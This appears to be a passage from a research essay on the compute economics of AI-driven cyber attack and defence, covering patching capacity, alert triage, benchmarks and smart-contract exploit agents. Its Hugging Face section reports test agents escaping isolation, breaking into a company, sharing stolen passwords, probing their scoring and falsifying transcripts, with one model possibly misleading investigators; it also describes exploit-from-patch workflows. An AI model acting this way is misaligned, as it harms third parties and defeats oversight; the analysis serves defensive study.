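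Skipping the tests is risky. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, link rushed patching to outages in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and others. They also report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found, which suggests compute alone wasn't enough.

### "Bugonomics"

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the scarce resource is moving from discovery to maintainers' capacity to check and fix. "Bugonomics" is their term for how the value of vulnerabilities changes when the costs of finding, proving and fixing them change. They write the cost of each accepted fix as

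cost per accepted fix = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N × π)

N is the number of candidate reports, and π is the fraction that are genuine vulnerabilities. C_G is the cost of generating the reports, C_V is the cost of checking them, C_R is the cost of preparing patches and tests, and C_T is the cost of the maintainers' work to prioritize, review and release the fixes. Cheaper AI lowers C_G most directly. If it also produces a larger share of wrong reports, π falls and people have to check more reports per fix, which can raise the total cost of each fix.

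Opus 4.6's search of Firefox produced 112 reports, of which 22 described vulnerabilities, so reviewers had to read about five reports for each vulnerability. If an expert charges $100 to $250 an hour and needs half an hour to two hours per report, checking costs $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. If the whole campaign cost $5,000 to $20,000, the search cost $227 to $909 per vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues chose these ranges for illustration because Anthropic hasn't published the campaign's cost or the time Mozilla's staff spent on it.

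Mozilla later showed that repair capacity can grow. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, and Mythos found 271 bugs for a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as highly severe, more than twice as many highly severe bugs as it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla had connected Mythos to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, checking patches and preparing releases, and few volunteer projects have similar systems.

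The paper relies on figures that companies chose to publish, mostly about campaigns that went well. Its equations add up costs but don't predict how attackers, vendors or buyers of exploits will respond when those costs change.

### When repair capacity runs out

Suppose maintainers can handle at most P patches a week. Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week, so take P = 23. Suppose also that attackers and defenders run the same model, find flaws in the same order, and use one unit of compute to find and confirm each flaw. Defenders must then fix as many flaws each week as attackers can find to leave them none to exploit.

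Defenders need 10 units a week against 10 hostile units, and 23 against 23, so the ratio of defensive to hostile units is 1. With a 24th hostile unit, the attackers find one flaw a week that nobody has time to fix. No amount of extra searching will fix that flaw, so the marginal ratio is infinite at that point. The table shows what happens as defenders search more.

| Defensive units per week (flaws found) | Flaws fixed per week | Known but unfixed after a year |
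|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 23 | 23 | 0 |
| 50 | 23 | 1,404 |
| 149 | 23 | 6,552 |

Beyond 23 units, the extra compute only produces a longer list of open flaws, which would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Compute can still help if it raises P. Suppose the maintainers have 46 hours a week and each fix takes them two hours. If agents supply a tested patch with every report, and reviewing it takes one hour, P doubles from 23 to 46 and the ratio stays at 1 up to 46 hostile units. But more searching makes the defense worse if each genuine report comes with four that aren't vulnerabilities, roughly as in the Firefox search, and each of those takes half an hour to dismiss. Each fix then takes four hours instead of two, and P falls to about 11.

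P is more rigid than real capacity. Tuskira counted about 1.5 repairs a day, or about 11 a week, in the first nine weeks of Anthropic's program, so the rate roughly doubled afterwards. Some of that rise came from patches for flaws reported earlier.

The counts are doubtful. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Bruce Schneier had already objected that the company asked for trust instead of releasing details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Anthropic may also be undercounting fixes, because maintainers sometimes patch flaws without announcing it. The backlog is probably less dangerous than Anthropic's severity ratings imply. Among the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical,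 while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

### How a patch helps attackers

A patch shows which code changed. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of the image library might see that the new one checks an image's width, and learn that the old one doesn't. The attacker then only has to write the exploit, without searching thousands of files for the flaw. Where the source code isn't public, attackers have to compare compiled programs, which used to require scarce expertise.

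Anthropic found that its models now do much of the work of turning patches into exploits. Mythos built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. It also built eight from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The first Firefox exploit was ready less than an hour after the patch appeared, 18 days before the release containing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours*. The slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that each Windows exploit cost about $2,000, and that Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of a company's managed devices. Anthropic says a real campaign would need further work.

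Suppose finding a flaw takes 100 units of compute and building the exploit takes 5. An attacker needs 105 units before the patch is public but only 5 afterwards, because the patch reveals the flaw. For an organization that hasn't installed the patch, the ratio of defensive to attacking compute is then 21 times as high for the same defense.

Open-source projects can't easily hide their fixes. They often keep a flaw secret until the patch is ready, but InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn small public clues into exploits before then. Attackers can also sometimes read a fix that users can't get. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers added to a project's main code but not to a released version. Finding these used to be very hard and is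 now very easy.

### Are organizations patching fast enough?

Verizon's 2026 data breach report covers more than 13,000 organizations. These organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws.

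*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail from Qualys, a security company that supplied some of the data. It counts one flaw on two machines as two instances. In 2025, 35% of instances were still open four weeks after the flaw joined the government list, up from 27% in 2024. Verizon's report suggests that this pace may be a "speed of light", or upper limit, for repair that depends on human decisions and scheduled changes. Abbasi concludes that more staff and tools can't close the gap and that repair must become automatic, but Qualys sells automatic repair and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

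In the same figures, the volume of repairs grew a lot, but their speed did not. Organizations closed about 343 million instances within four weeks in 2025, five times the total that existed four years earlier. A fixed P therefore describes a small open-source team better than it describes patch installation, where software can update thousands of machines at once.

Installing patches faster can't stop attacks that begin before a patch exists, so defenders have to find the flaw first or contain the intruder. Google's threat researchers found that in 2018 attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025 the estimate was seven days before the patch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) does not attribute the 2025 breaches directly to AI.

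Defenders can also choose what to fix first. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count in which only about 1% of the flaws published in 2025 were confirmed to have been used in attacks by the end of the year. A team that could pick out that 1% would need far less repair capacity. Picking them out will become harder if exploits keep costing around $2,000, because attackers can then afford to use flaws they once ignored.

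### Automated repair and removing flaws in bulk

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested whether machines could repair software flaws themselves. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 of the 63 (68%). DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, which gave rates of 77% and 61%, but has since corrected the total. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

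The average cost was about $152 per task, but a task could be proving that a flaw exists, assessing a report or writing a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on compute and AI models at $359,000. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws, although the total also covers other tasks and work that the seven teams duplicated. The systems also found 18 real flaws, six of them in C, and produced 11 patches, all for flaws in Java code.

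Cybersecurity Dive reports that after the contest, the teams found 83 flaws in more than 30 real projects by March 2026, though operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt the tools. Companies that own their code can move faster. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with the 23 in open-source projects. It attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software.

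These tools still repair flaws one at a time. A change to a program's design can block a whole category of attacks, including those that use flaws nobody has found. In logs of AI searches of Firefox, Mozilla's engineers saw the model repeatedly try to escape the browser's restrictions by altering shared objects that privileged code relies on. The attempts failed because Mozilla had earlier locked those objects by default. Suppose such a change takes as much of the maintainers' time as 50 ordinary patches and removes 1,000 flaws. At 23 patches a week, the change would take about two weeks, while fixing the flaws separately would take 43.

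Rewriting old code in a memory-safe language such as Rust works in a similar way. The language rejects most code that could read or write outside its own memory, so the faulty function in the image library would probably never have run. But a rewrite needs much more review than a patch and can introduce new mistakes.

Formal verification could make the review depend less on people. A programmer states a property, for example that the library never writes outside its memory, and a computer checks a proof that the code always has it. Agents can use compute to search for a proof, and the checker rejects wrong ones. People still have to decide which properties to prove. That is hardest for logic flaws, such as letting the wrong user approve a payment. Pesoli and colleagues note that these flaws depend on what a particular application is supposed to allow.

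Even a perfect fix protects a machine only once it is installed. In health care, patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

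## How much compute does it take to catch an AI agent that is already inside?

Until an organization patches a flaw, it relies on detecting anyone who exploits it. Software compares new entries in the network's logs with rules or past behavior and raises an alert when something looks wrong, such as when a web server that normally just answers visitors starts reading stored passwords. An analyst or AI agent then checks which account was responsible, what ran just before, and whether that account accessed other machines. If the attack is real, the defenders isolate the affected machines, then remove the intruder and repair the damage.

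Because there is far more honest activity than hostile activity, the compute defenders need depends mostly on the size of the network and the number of false alarms, and much less on the intruder's compute.

### False alarms on rare events

Suppose a company's computers handle a million login sessions a day, and an intruding AI agent accounts for ten of them. The company's detector flags 90% of hostile sessions and 1% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule,

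chance that an alert is real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)a)

where b is the base rate (the fraction of sessions that are hostile), d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. Here b is one in 100,000, so the chance is about 0.09%. The detector raises nine real alerts a day and about 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes each, analysts would need almost 1,700 hours a day to check them all.

AI agents could check the alarms instead. Suppose each check takes 50,000 tokens and the intruder uses 10 million tokens a day. The table shows how the compute the defender needs depends on the false alarm rate.

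| False alarm rate | Alerts per day | Chance that an alert is real | Tokens for checking | Ratio to intruder's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,009 | 0.09% | 500 million | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 50 million | 5 |
| 0.01% | 109 | 8% | 5.5 million | 0.5 |

Catching 99% of hostile sessions instead of 90% would add only about one alert a day, so the defender can handle the alerts from a more sensitive detector as long as it doesn't raise more false alarms.

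The average ratio in the first row is 50, but the marginal ratio is only about 0.05, because an eleventh hostile session uses another million of the intruder's tokens and adds 0.9 of an alert, which takes 45,000 tokens to check. Detection therefore takes nearly the same amount of compute whatever the intruder's size, and the average ratio falls as the intruder runs more sessions. Companies also use this compute when nobody attacks them. If 1,000 such companies watch their networks and only one has an intruder, the ratio across all of them is about 50,000 at the highest false alarm rate in the table and about 500 at the lowest.

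A first check that uses little compute can reduce the total, as it does in spam and fraud classifiers. Suppose a small model reads each of the 10,009 alerts using 1,000 tokens per alert, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 108 alerts remain for the larger model, and the total falls from 500 million tokens to about 15 million, a ratio of 1.5, but the company now misses 19% of hostile sessions instead of 10%.

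An intruder can make defenders use more compute by setting off alarms on purpose. If a decoy takes 1,000 tokens to create and 50,000 to investigate, the marginal ratio of defensive to offensive compute is 50. But decoys also alert the defenders to the intrusion, so they are a poor choice for an intruder that needs to stay hidden.

Speed also matters, as in Lohn's delay model. Agents can check thousands of alerts in parallel, so more compute can shorten the time a real alert waits to be checked.

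### The same models on attack and defense

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measures how well models attack and investigate for a given amount of money. The offensive test, Cybench, has 39 challenges from hacking contests, in which an agent with a command line has to obtain a hidden piece of text. The defensive test, from the log-search software company Splunk, has 31 questions about a vandalized website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. The agent has to find the answers in the logs. Each model attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

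DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the hacking challenges with a spending limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with the full $2.10. On defense, it scored 73.0% with a limit of $2.10 and 73.9% with $4.20, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The table compares it with two closed models.

| Model | Offense, $0.80 | Offense, full budget | Defense, $0.80 | Defense, full budget |
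|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues derived the $0.80 figures from the full-budget runs by counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. The $4.20 figure for Flash comes from a separate run.

A flat defensive curve can mean that defense takes little compute. Opus 4.8 earned nearly all its points without spending more than $0.80 on any question, which left little for a larger budget to improve. Dividing the published totals by the number of attempts gives an average of about 31 cents per defensive question, compared with 81 cents per hacking challenge. The strongest models came close to their best defensive scores within about 20 tool calls, such as log searches. An agent can stop once it finds the entry that answers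 the question. If real investigations are like this, a defender needs little more compute to investigate an attack that used a lot of compute than one that used little.

Flash's flat curve is less encouraging because it levels off at 73%. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money often paid for more searches after an agent had already missed the important field in the logs. A defender in that position needs a better model or better instructions, since more tokens won't help much.

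The comparison between the $2.10 and $4.20 spending limits is also weaker than it looks. Flash spent about 47 cents per question under the $2.10 limit and 42 cents under the $4.20 limit, so doubling the limit didn't increase its spending. A separate limit of 250 messages cut off 8 of its 93 attempts in the first run and 14 in the second, which may have hidden some improvement. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 6.9 points on defense but only 2.6 on offense from the money above $0.80.

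Refusals distort the offensive scores of some other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking attempts and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. In a later run, after OpenAI verified the testers' account, Sol's offensive score rose to 87.2%, but its defensive score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute these changes to verification alone, because other conditions may have changed between the runs.

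The defensive scores may be inflated because the Splunk data have been public since 2017 and models may have memorized the answers. Given only the questions, with no logs or tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. Defense may therefore cost more on unfamiliar data than it did in these tests. Fable 5's results are better evidence that investigation can be cheap, because it earned only 14.6% from the questions alone but 88.4% with the logs, at about 34 cents and three tool calls per question.

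The test also begins after someone has noticed the incident and asked a precise question about it, so it doesn't measure how well a model picks nine real alerts out of 10,009. If each alert in the earlier example took one 31-cent question to settle, checking them all would cost about $3,100 a day at a false alarm rate of 1% and $34 at 0.01%. An alert may need several questions, and the 31 cents excludes the cost of storing logs, running the search software and paying analysts.

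### Near-parity in a live contest

In the matches run by Balassone and colleagues, the defenders lost their lead over the attackers when they also had to keep their service running. The attackers then led by 4.3 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 13.6-point lead for defenders to a 22.3-point lead for attackers, so the true difference could substantially favor either side.

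Defenders lost much of their early advantage by breaking things. They often changed settings that weren't vulnerable, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect some agents. If a company's agent disconnects the payment server in response to a false alarm, it causes the same outage an attacker might have wanted.

The strictest measure, which also required keeping every intruder out, is biased toward defenders because it counts a defense as complete even when the attackers simply failed to find a way in.

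For teams with complete records, Balassone and colleagues recorded average model costs of about $4.50 per team. Each team's bill combines its attacking and defending agents, so it doesn't show how the cost of defense compares with the cost of attack. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. They also shared stolen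 passwords, which makes them harder opponents than the attackers in Lohn's third model, who don't share what they gain.

The technical report by OpenAI gives most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to take a compromised server offline |
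| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and begins containment |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

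The first two alerts came from earlier misbehavior in the same kind of test, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with noticing the attack. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data, and several related warnings revealed the intrusion. AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruders had done, which passwords they had touched and which activity was a decoy. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

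The intruders were still faster at first. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that alerts used to reach responders more slowly on weekends.

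The way the agents worked may have helped the defenders. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's later technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do. This exploration leaves a record at every step, so an agent that already knew where to find what it wanted would leave fewer records.

OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, yet it didn't begin containment until nine days after the break-in started. More compute for detection probably wouldn't have helped much, because the monitoring tools had already raised alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert that finally led to containment came from agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not from the attack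 on Hugging Face.

Once OpenAI's responders understood the problem, their first steps needed almost no compute. In the early hours of July 20, they shut down six workloads the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to communicate. Rebuilding the affected systems took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but it found and stopped another version on July 29.

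OpenAI later tested a safeguard from its commercial products, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each attempt tested. The report doesn't give the number of harmless actions it would also have flagged, so the burden of using it on every research job is unknown.

### When the defender's model refuses to help

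Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. METR ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave it access without them.

This partly reverses the defender's usual advantage in models. The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's normal safeguards, while the company they attacked had to use a model that anyone can download. GLM-5.2 was good enough, but in a harder case the refusals could leave a defender with a model several months behind the attackers'. Defenders can avoid some of this problem by arranging access to a suitable model before they need it, as Hugging Face now advises.

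### What the responders spent

The published figures aren't enough to calculate an exchange ratio for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute its agents used on the attack, and Hugging Face hasn't disclosed what it spent on detection, analysis or repair.

Invented figures can at least show which uses of compute matter. Suppose each of the 700 agents used 5 million tokens on the attack, or 3.5 billion in total. If Hugging Face's agents read each of 17,000 events ten times, at 2,000 tokens a reading, they used 340 million tokens on analysis, about a tenth of the attackers' total. This leaves out the compute Hugging Face had used to watch its network on days without an attack, which could easily be larger.

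METR disclosed that its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, used about $400,000 of free API credits over six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. At the price AISI paid for its tests of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a transcript of 10 million tokens would have cost about $8.50 to produce. The average cost of studying a transcript was roughly 36 times that. But METR was trying to understand, after the attack was over, why the agents behaved as they did and how they cooperated, and a company doesn't need to know either to evict an intruder.

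Despite the money spent, the account wasn't fully reliable. The investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that people didn't notice for some time and often adopted the attackers' view of events. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it misled the investigators. The attacking agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were only small tests and were easy to spot, but a defender that relies on logs has to keep them where an intruder can't change them.

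## How do the payoffs of attack and defense change the ratio?

How much compute each side uses depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose. A thief stops searching for flaws when the search costs more than the likely loot, and a company stops adding protection when it would cost more than the harm it prevents. Payoffs therefore change the available ratio even if both sides' tools stay the same. They can also lower the required ratio, because a defender may only have to make an attack unprofitable, which can take less compute than blocking it.

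Payoffs are usually hard to measure, but an exception is smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can see how much money a contract holds and often read its code. A flaw in the code may let an attacker take the money in a single transaction.

### Thieves, bounty hunters and owners

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system that turns an ordinary language model into an agent that attacks smart contracts. The agent fetches a contract's code and settings, guesses where a flaw might be, and writes a program to exploit it. A1 then runs the program on a private copy of the blockchain. The exploit works if the program ends with more money than it started with. Otherwise, the agent reads the error messages and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

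Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 past thefts, and at least one run succeeded on 26 of them. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59. The three cheapest models succeeded in 15 to 18% of their runs at an average cost of about ten cents or less.

Now suppose that thieves and bounty hunters both have A1. A bounty hunter reports flaws to a contract's owner in return for a reward. Let c be the cost of scanning one contract, ρ the fraction of contracts with an exploitable flaw, and V the money a thief could take from a flawed one. If thieves and bounty hunters are equally likely to find a flaw first, a thief's expected profit per scan is

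ρV/2 − c

A thief's expected profit, ρV/2 − c, is zero when V = 2c/ρ. With c = $3 and ρ = 0.1%, the thief breaks even on contracts where $6,000 is at risk. A bounty hunter who receives a fraction b of V has an expected profit of ρbV/2 − c and breaks even when V = 2c/(bρ), which is $60,000 with a 10% bounty.

Dividing the second threshold by the first gives 1/b. The cost of a scan, the rarity of flaws and the odds of being first cancel out, so the tenfold gap comes from the bounty rate alone. Cheaper scans don't narrow the gap. At $0.30 per scan, many more contracts would be worth robbing, but thieves would break even at $600 and bounty hunters at $6,000.

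The gap disappears for an owner who would lose the full value. That owner expects to save ρV/2 − c per scan and so breaks even at $6,000, as the thief does. An owner who scans the contract before launching it has no one to race, which lowers the threshold to c/ρ, or $3,000. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Zhou recommending that project teams run tools like A1 on their own contracts continuously rather than wait for outsiders to find the flaws.

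If 1,000 owners each scan their own contract once and one thief scans them all, both sides use 1,000 scans and the ratio of defensive to offensive compute is 1. If ten rival thieves each scan them all, the ratio falls to 0.1. So defenders don't need much compute here, but someone needs a reason to pay for it. If owners don't scan, thieves have a reason to scan contracts holding between $6,000 and $60,000, but bounty hunters don't.

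Thieves can also reinvest more than bounty hunters. Finding one flaw takes about 1,000 scans, which cost $3,000. A $100,000 theft therefore pays for about 33,000 more scans, while a $10,000 bounty pays for about 3,300. If each side is equally likely to find a flaw first, those scans would lead to about 17 more thefts or fewer than two more bounties.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models honest and criminal hackers who each choose how hard to search. In the model, a higher bounty for severe flaws makes the honest hackers more likely to find them first and the criminals less likely. But closing the gap completely would take a bounty equal to all the money at risk, which would save the owner nothing, while a scan costs the owner $3.

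The dollar thresholds are less reliable than the tenfold gap. The assumed $3 is below o3-pro's average cost, and the formula assumes that a scan always finds the flaw, although o3-pro missed almost half. Counting people's time, which the formula also leaves out, would raise the thresholds for everyone. The risk of prison would raise only the thief's threshold, but perhaps not by much. The same press report puts the enforcement rate for cybercrime at an estimated 0.05%. At that rate, a thief who regarded prison as a $1 million loss would need $500 more per theft.

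Owners benefit from scanning early. Gervais and Zhou worked out how long the flaws behind 19 of the thefts had existed before anyone used them, and for half it was more than 24 days. They estimate that A1 running o3-pro would have produced an exploit before the real attacker in 46.5% of cases if it had started immediately, and in 21.0% if it had started a week later. Those attackers didn't have A1, so future attackers may leave owners less time.

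### What agents earned from real contracts

Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested how much money agents could steal. Their 2025 benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together exploited 207 of them and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. Those 19 were worth up to $4.6 million, but two flaws accounted for 92% of that value.

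The researchers had picked contracts they knew were flawed, so these totals don't measure profit. To estimate profit, they ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left an average profit of about $109 per exploit.

Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is 0.07%, close to the 0.1% in the A1 calculation, but with so few flaws the true share could be several times higher or lower. Each flaw cost $1,738 to find and brought in $1,847, so a thief would have lost money if a rival had reached half the flaws first. A bounty hunter paid 10% of the takings would have earned about $185 per flaw, far less than it cost to find. An owner could have spent $1.22 on a scan to avoid an expected loss of $1.30, so scanning such small contracts was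 barely worthwhile even for owners.

Many contracts have no owner who would do this. The researchers got no reply from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developers of the other. An honest hacker rescued the money in the first, but an attacker took about $1,000 from the second four days after the agent found the flaw. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) reports that Truebit lost $26 million through a flaw almost five years old, and that Futureswap, which seemed abandoned, lost more than $400,000. Some people speculated that AI had helped attackers search old code, but there was no proof.

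Even active developers may have too little at stake, because much of the money in a contract can belong to its users. If developers would bear only a tenth of the loss, their break-even value in a race with thieves is $60,000, the same as a bounty hunter's.

### Is it harder to fix a contract than to rob it?

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) uses 541 real attacks to test how well AI agents detect, exploit and patch flaws. An agent running GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching.

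The scores measure different things, so they don't show that attacking is twice as easy as repairing. For detection, the agent had to name both the type of flaw and the function that contained it. For exploitation, it received both facts in advance, and its score was the share of the real attacker's profit it reproduced. For patching, it also saw the transactions from the attack, but a patch counted only if it stopped the attack and let normal transactions through. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches blocked 98.9% of attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches passed both tests.

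GPT-5.5 cost $1.30 per detection attempt, $2.39 per exploit attempt and $2.31 per patch attempt. If success at each stage is independent, an attacker who has to detect and exploit a flaw pays $3.69 for a 16% chance of success, or about $23 per success. A defender who has to detect and patch it pays $3.61 for a 9% chance, or about $41 per success, which is about 1.8 times as much. This comparison is rough because it treats partial profits as a success rate and the three tests used different sets of contracts. But the median attack in the benchmark earned $49,000, so a difference of $18 would hardly affect either side's decision.

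A bigger problem for defenders is that they couldn't have patched most of these contracts. Only 153 of the 541 were designed to let the owner replace the code. Owners of the other 72% would have had to find the flaw before launch or move the money out.

The agents also had more trouble finding unfamiliar flaws. Opus 4.7's detection score was 36.3% on older attacks but 20.9% on attacks from 2025 onward, which the models are unlikely to have read about. Both sides face this difficulty, because thieves also have to find a flaw. An earlier benchmark, EVMbench, produced higher scores, up to 45.6% for detection and 72.2% for exploiting a selected set of flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) criticizes it for testing few combinations of models and tools and for relying on data from auditing contests.

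Thieves don't need the most expensive model. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on exploitation at $0.37 per case, while Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45. An attacker with the cheaper model can profit from much smaller contracts.

### Making an attack unprofitable

A defender has almost no chance to intervene once a theft from a smart contract begins. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts a "dumb idea" because a human process is a security feature. A bank employee, for example, can question a transfer before the money leaves. On most other systems, a defender can reduce an attacker's gains by ending the intrusion quickly.

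Majumdar and Chavan's model of deterrence includes both early discovery and quick repair. Like their proof about rounds of testing, they built it for defending AI systems, but it could apply to any flaw that both attackers and defenders are looking for. Its numbers are illustrative. The defender first decides how much to invest in discovery and repair, then the attacker sees this and decides how hard to search.

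Let m be the rate at which the defender discovers the flaw and μ the rate at which it repairs a break-in, so that an intruder keeps access for an average time of 1/μ. The attacker gains v per unit of time with access. Each unit of its search effort, a, costs c_A and adds r to its own discovery rate. Its chance of finding the flaw first is ra/(ra + m), so its expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A a

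The first bit of effort brings the highest return. When a is very small, the chance of winning is about ra/m, so each unit of effort earns about vr/(mμ). The attacker gives up if that is no more than the unit's cost, which means that

mμ ≥ vr/c_A

This condition doesn't depend on the attacker's total budget. A profit-seeking group with a hundred times as much compute as another is no harder to deter from a given target if both have the same costs and returns per unit of compute.

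The product of the discovery and repair rates must reach the threshold θ = vr/c_A. If a unit of discovery costs κ and a unit of repair costs η, the cheapest combination that does so has a gross cost of 2√(κηθ). If an attacker's threshold is ten times as high, gross spending must therefore rise about 3.2 times, because raising both rates by that factor raises their product tenfold.

If the defender can improve only one rate, that rate has to rise tenfold. This is true of smart contracts, where faster repair doesn't help because the thief takes everything at once. Deterring a thief from a contract that holds ten times as much money takes ten times the discovery rate.

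The exchange ratio depends on why the attacker is stronger. In Majumdar and Chavan's baseline, v is 4 and m, μ, r and c_A are all 1. Suppose that discovery and repair also cost 1 per unit. The table compares what the defender has to add to deter the attacker with what the attacker would spend if the defense stayed at its baseline. A deterred attacker spends nothing, so its actual spending can't be the denominator.

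| Attacker | Threshold θ | Attacker's spending if not deterred | Extra defense needed to deter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the prize | 40 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 2 |
| Ten times as good at searching | 40 | 0.53 | 10.6 | 20 |

A bigger prize makes the attacker spend more, so the ratio stays at 2. An attacker with a better model poses the same threat with a tenth of the spending, which raises the ratio to 20. In both cases, the defender's extra spending grows by a factor of more than 3.2, because its existing defenses cover a smaller share of the defense it needs.

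Partial improvements in defense can make the attacker try harder. With ten times the prize, raising the defender's discovery rate from 1 to 10 leads the attacker to increase its effort from 5.3 to 10, but its chance of getting in still falls from 84% to 50%. A rise in hostile compute therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the defense is failing.

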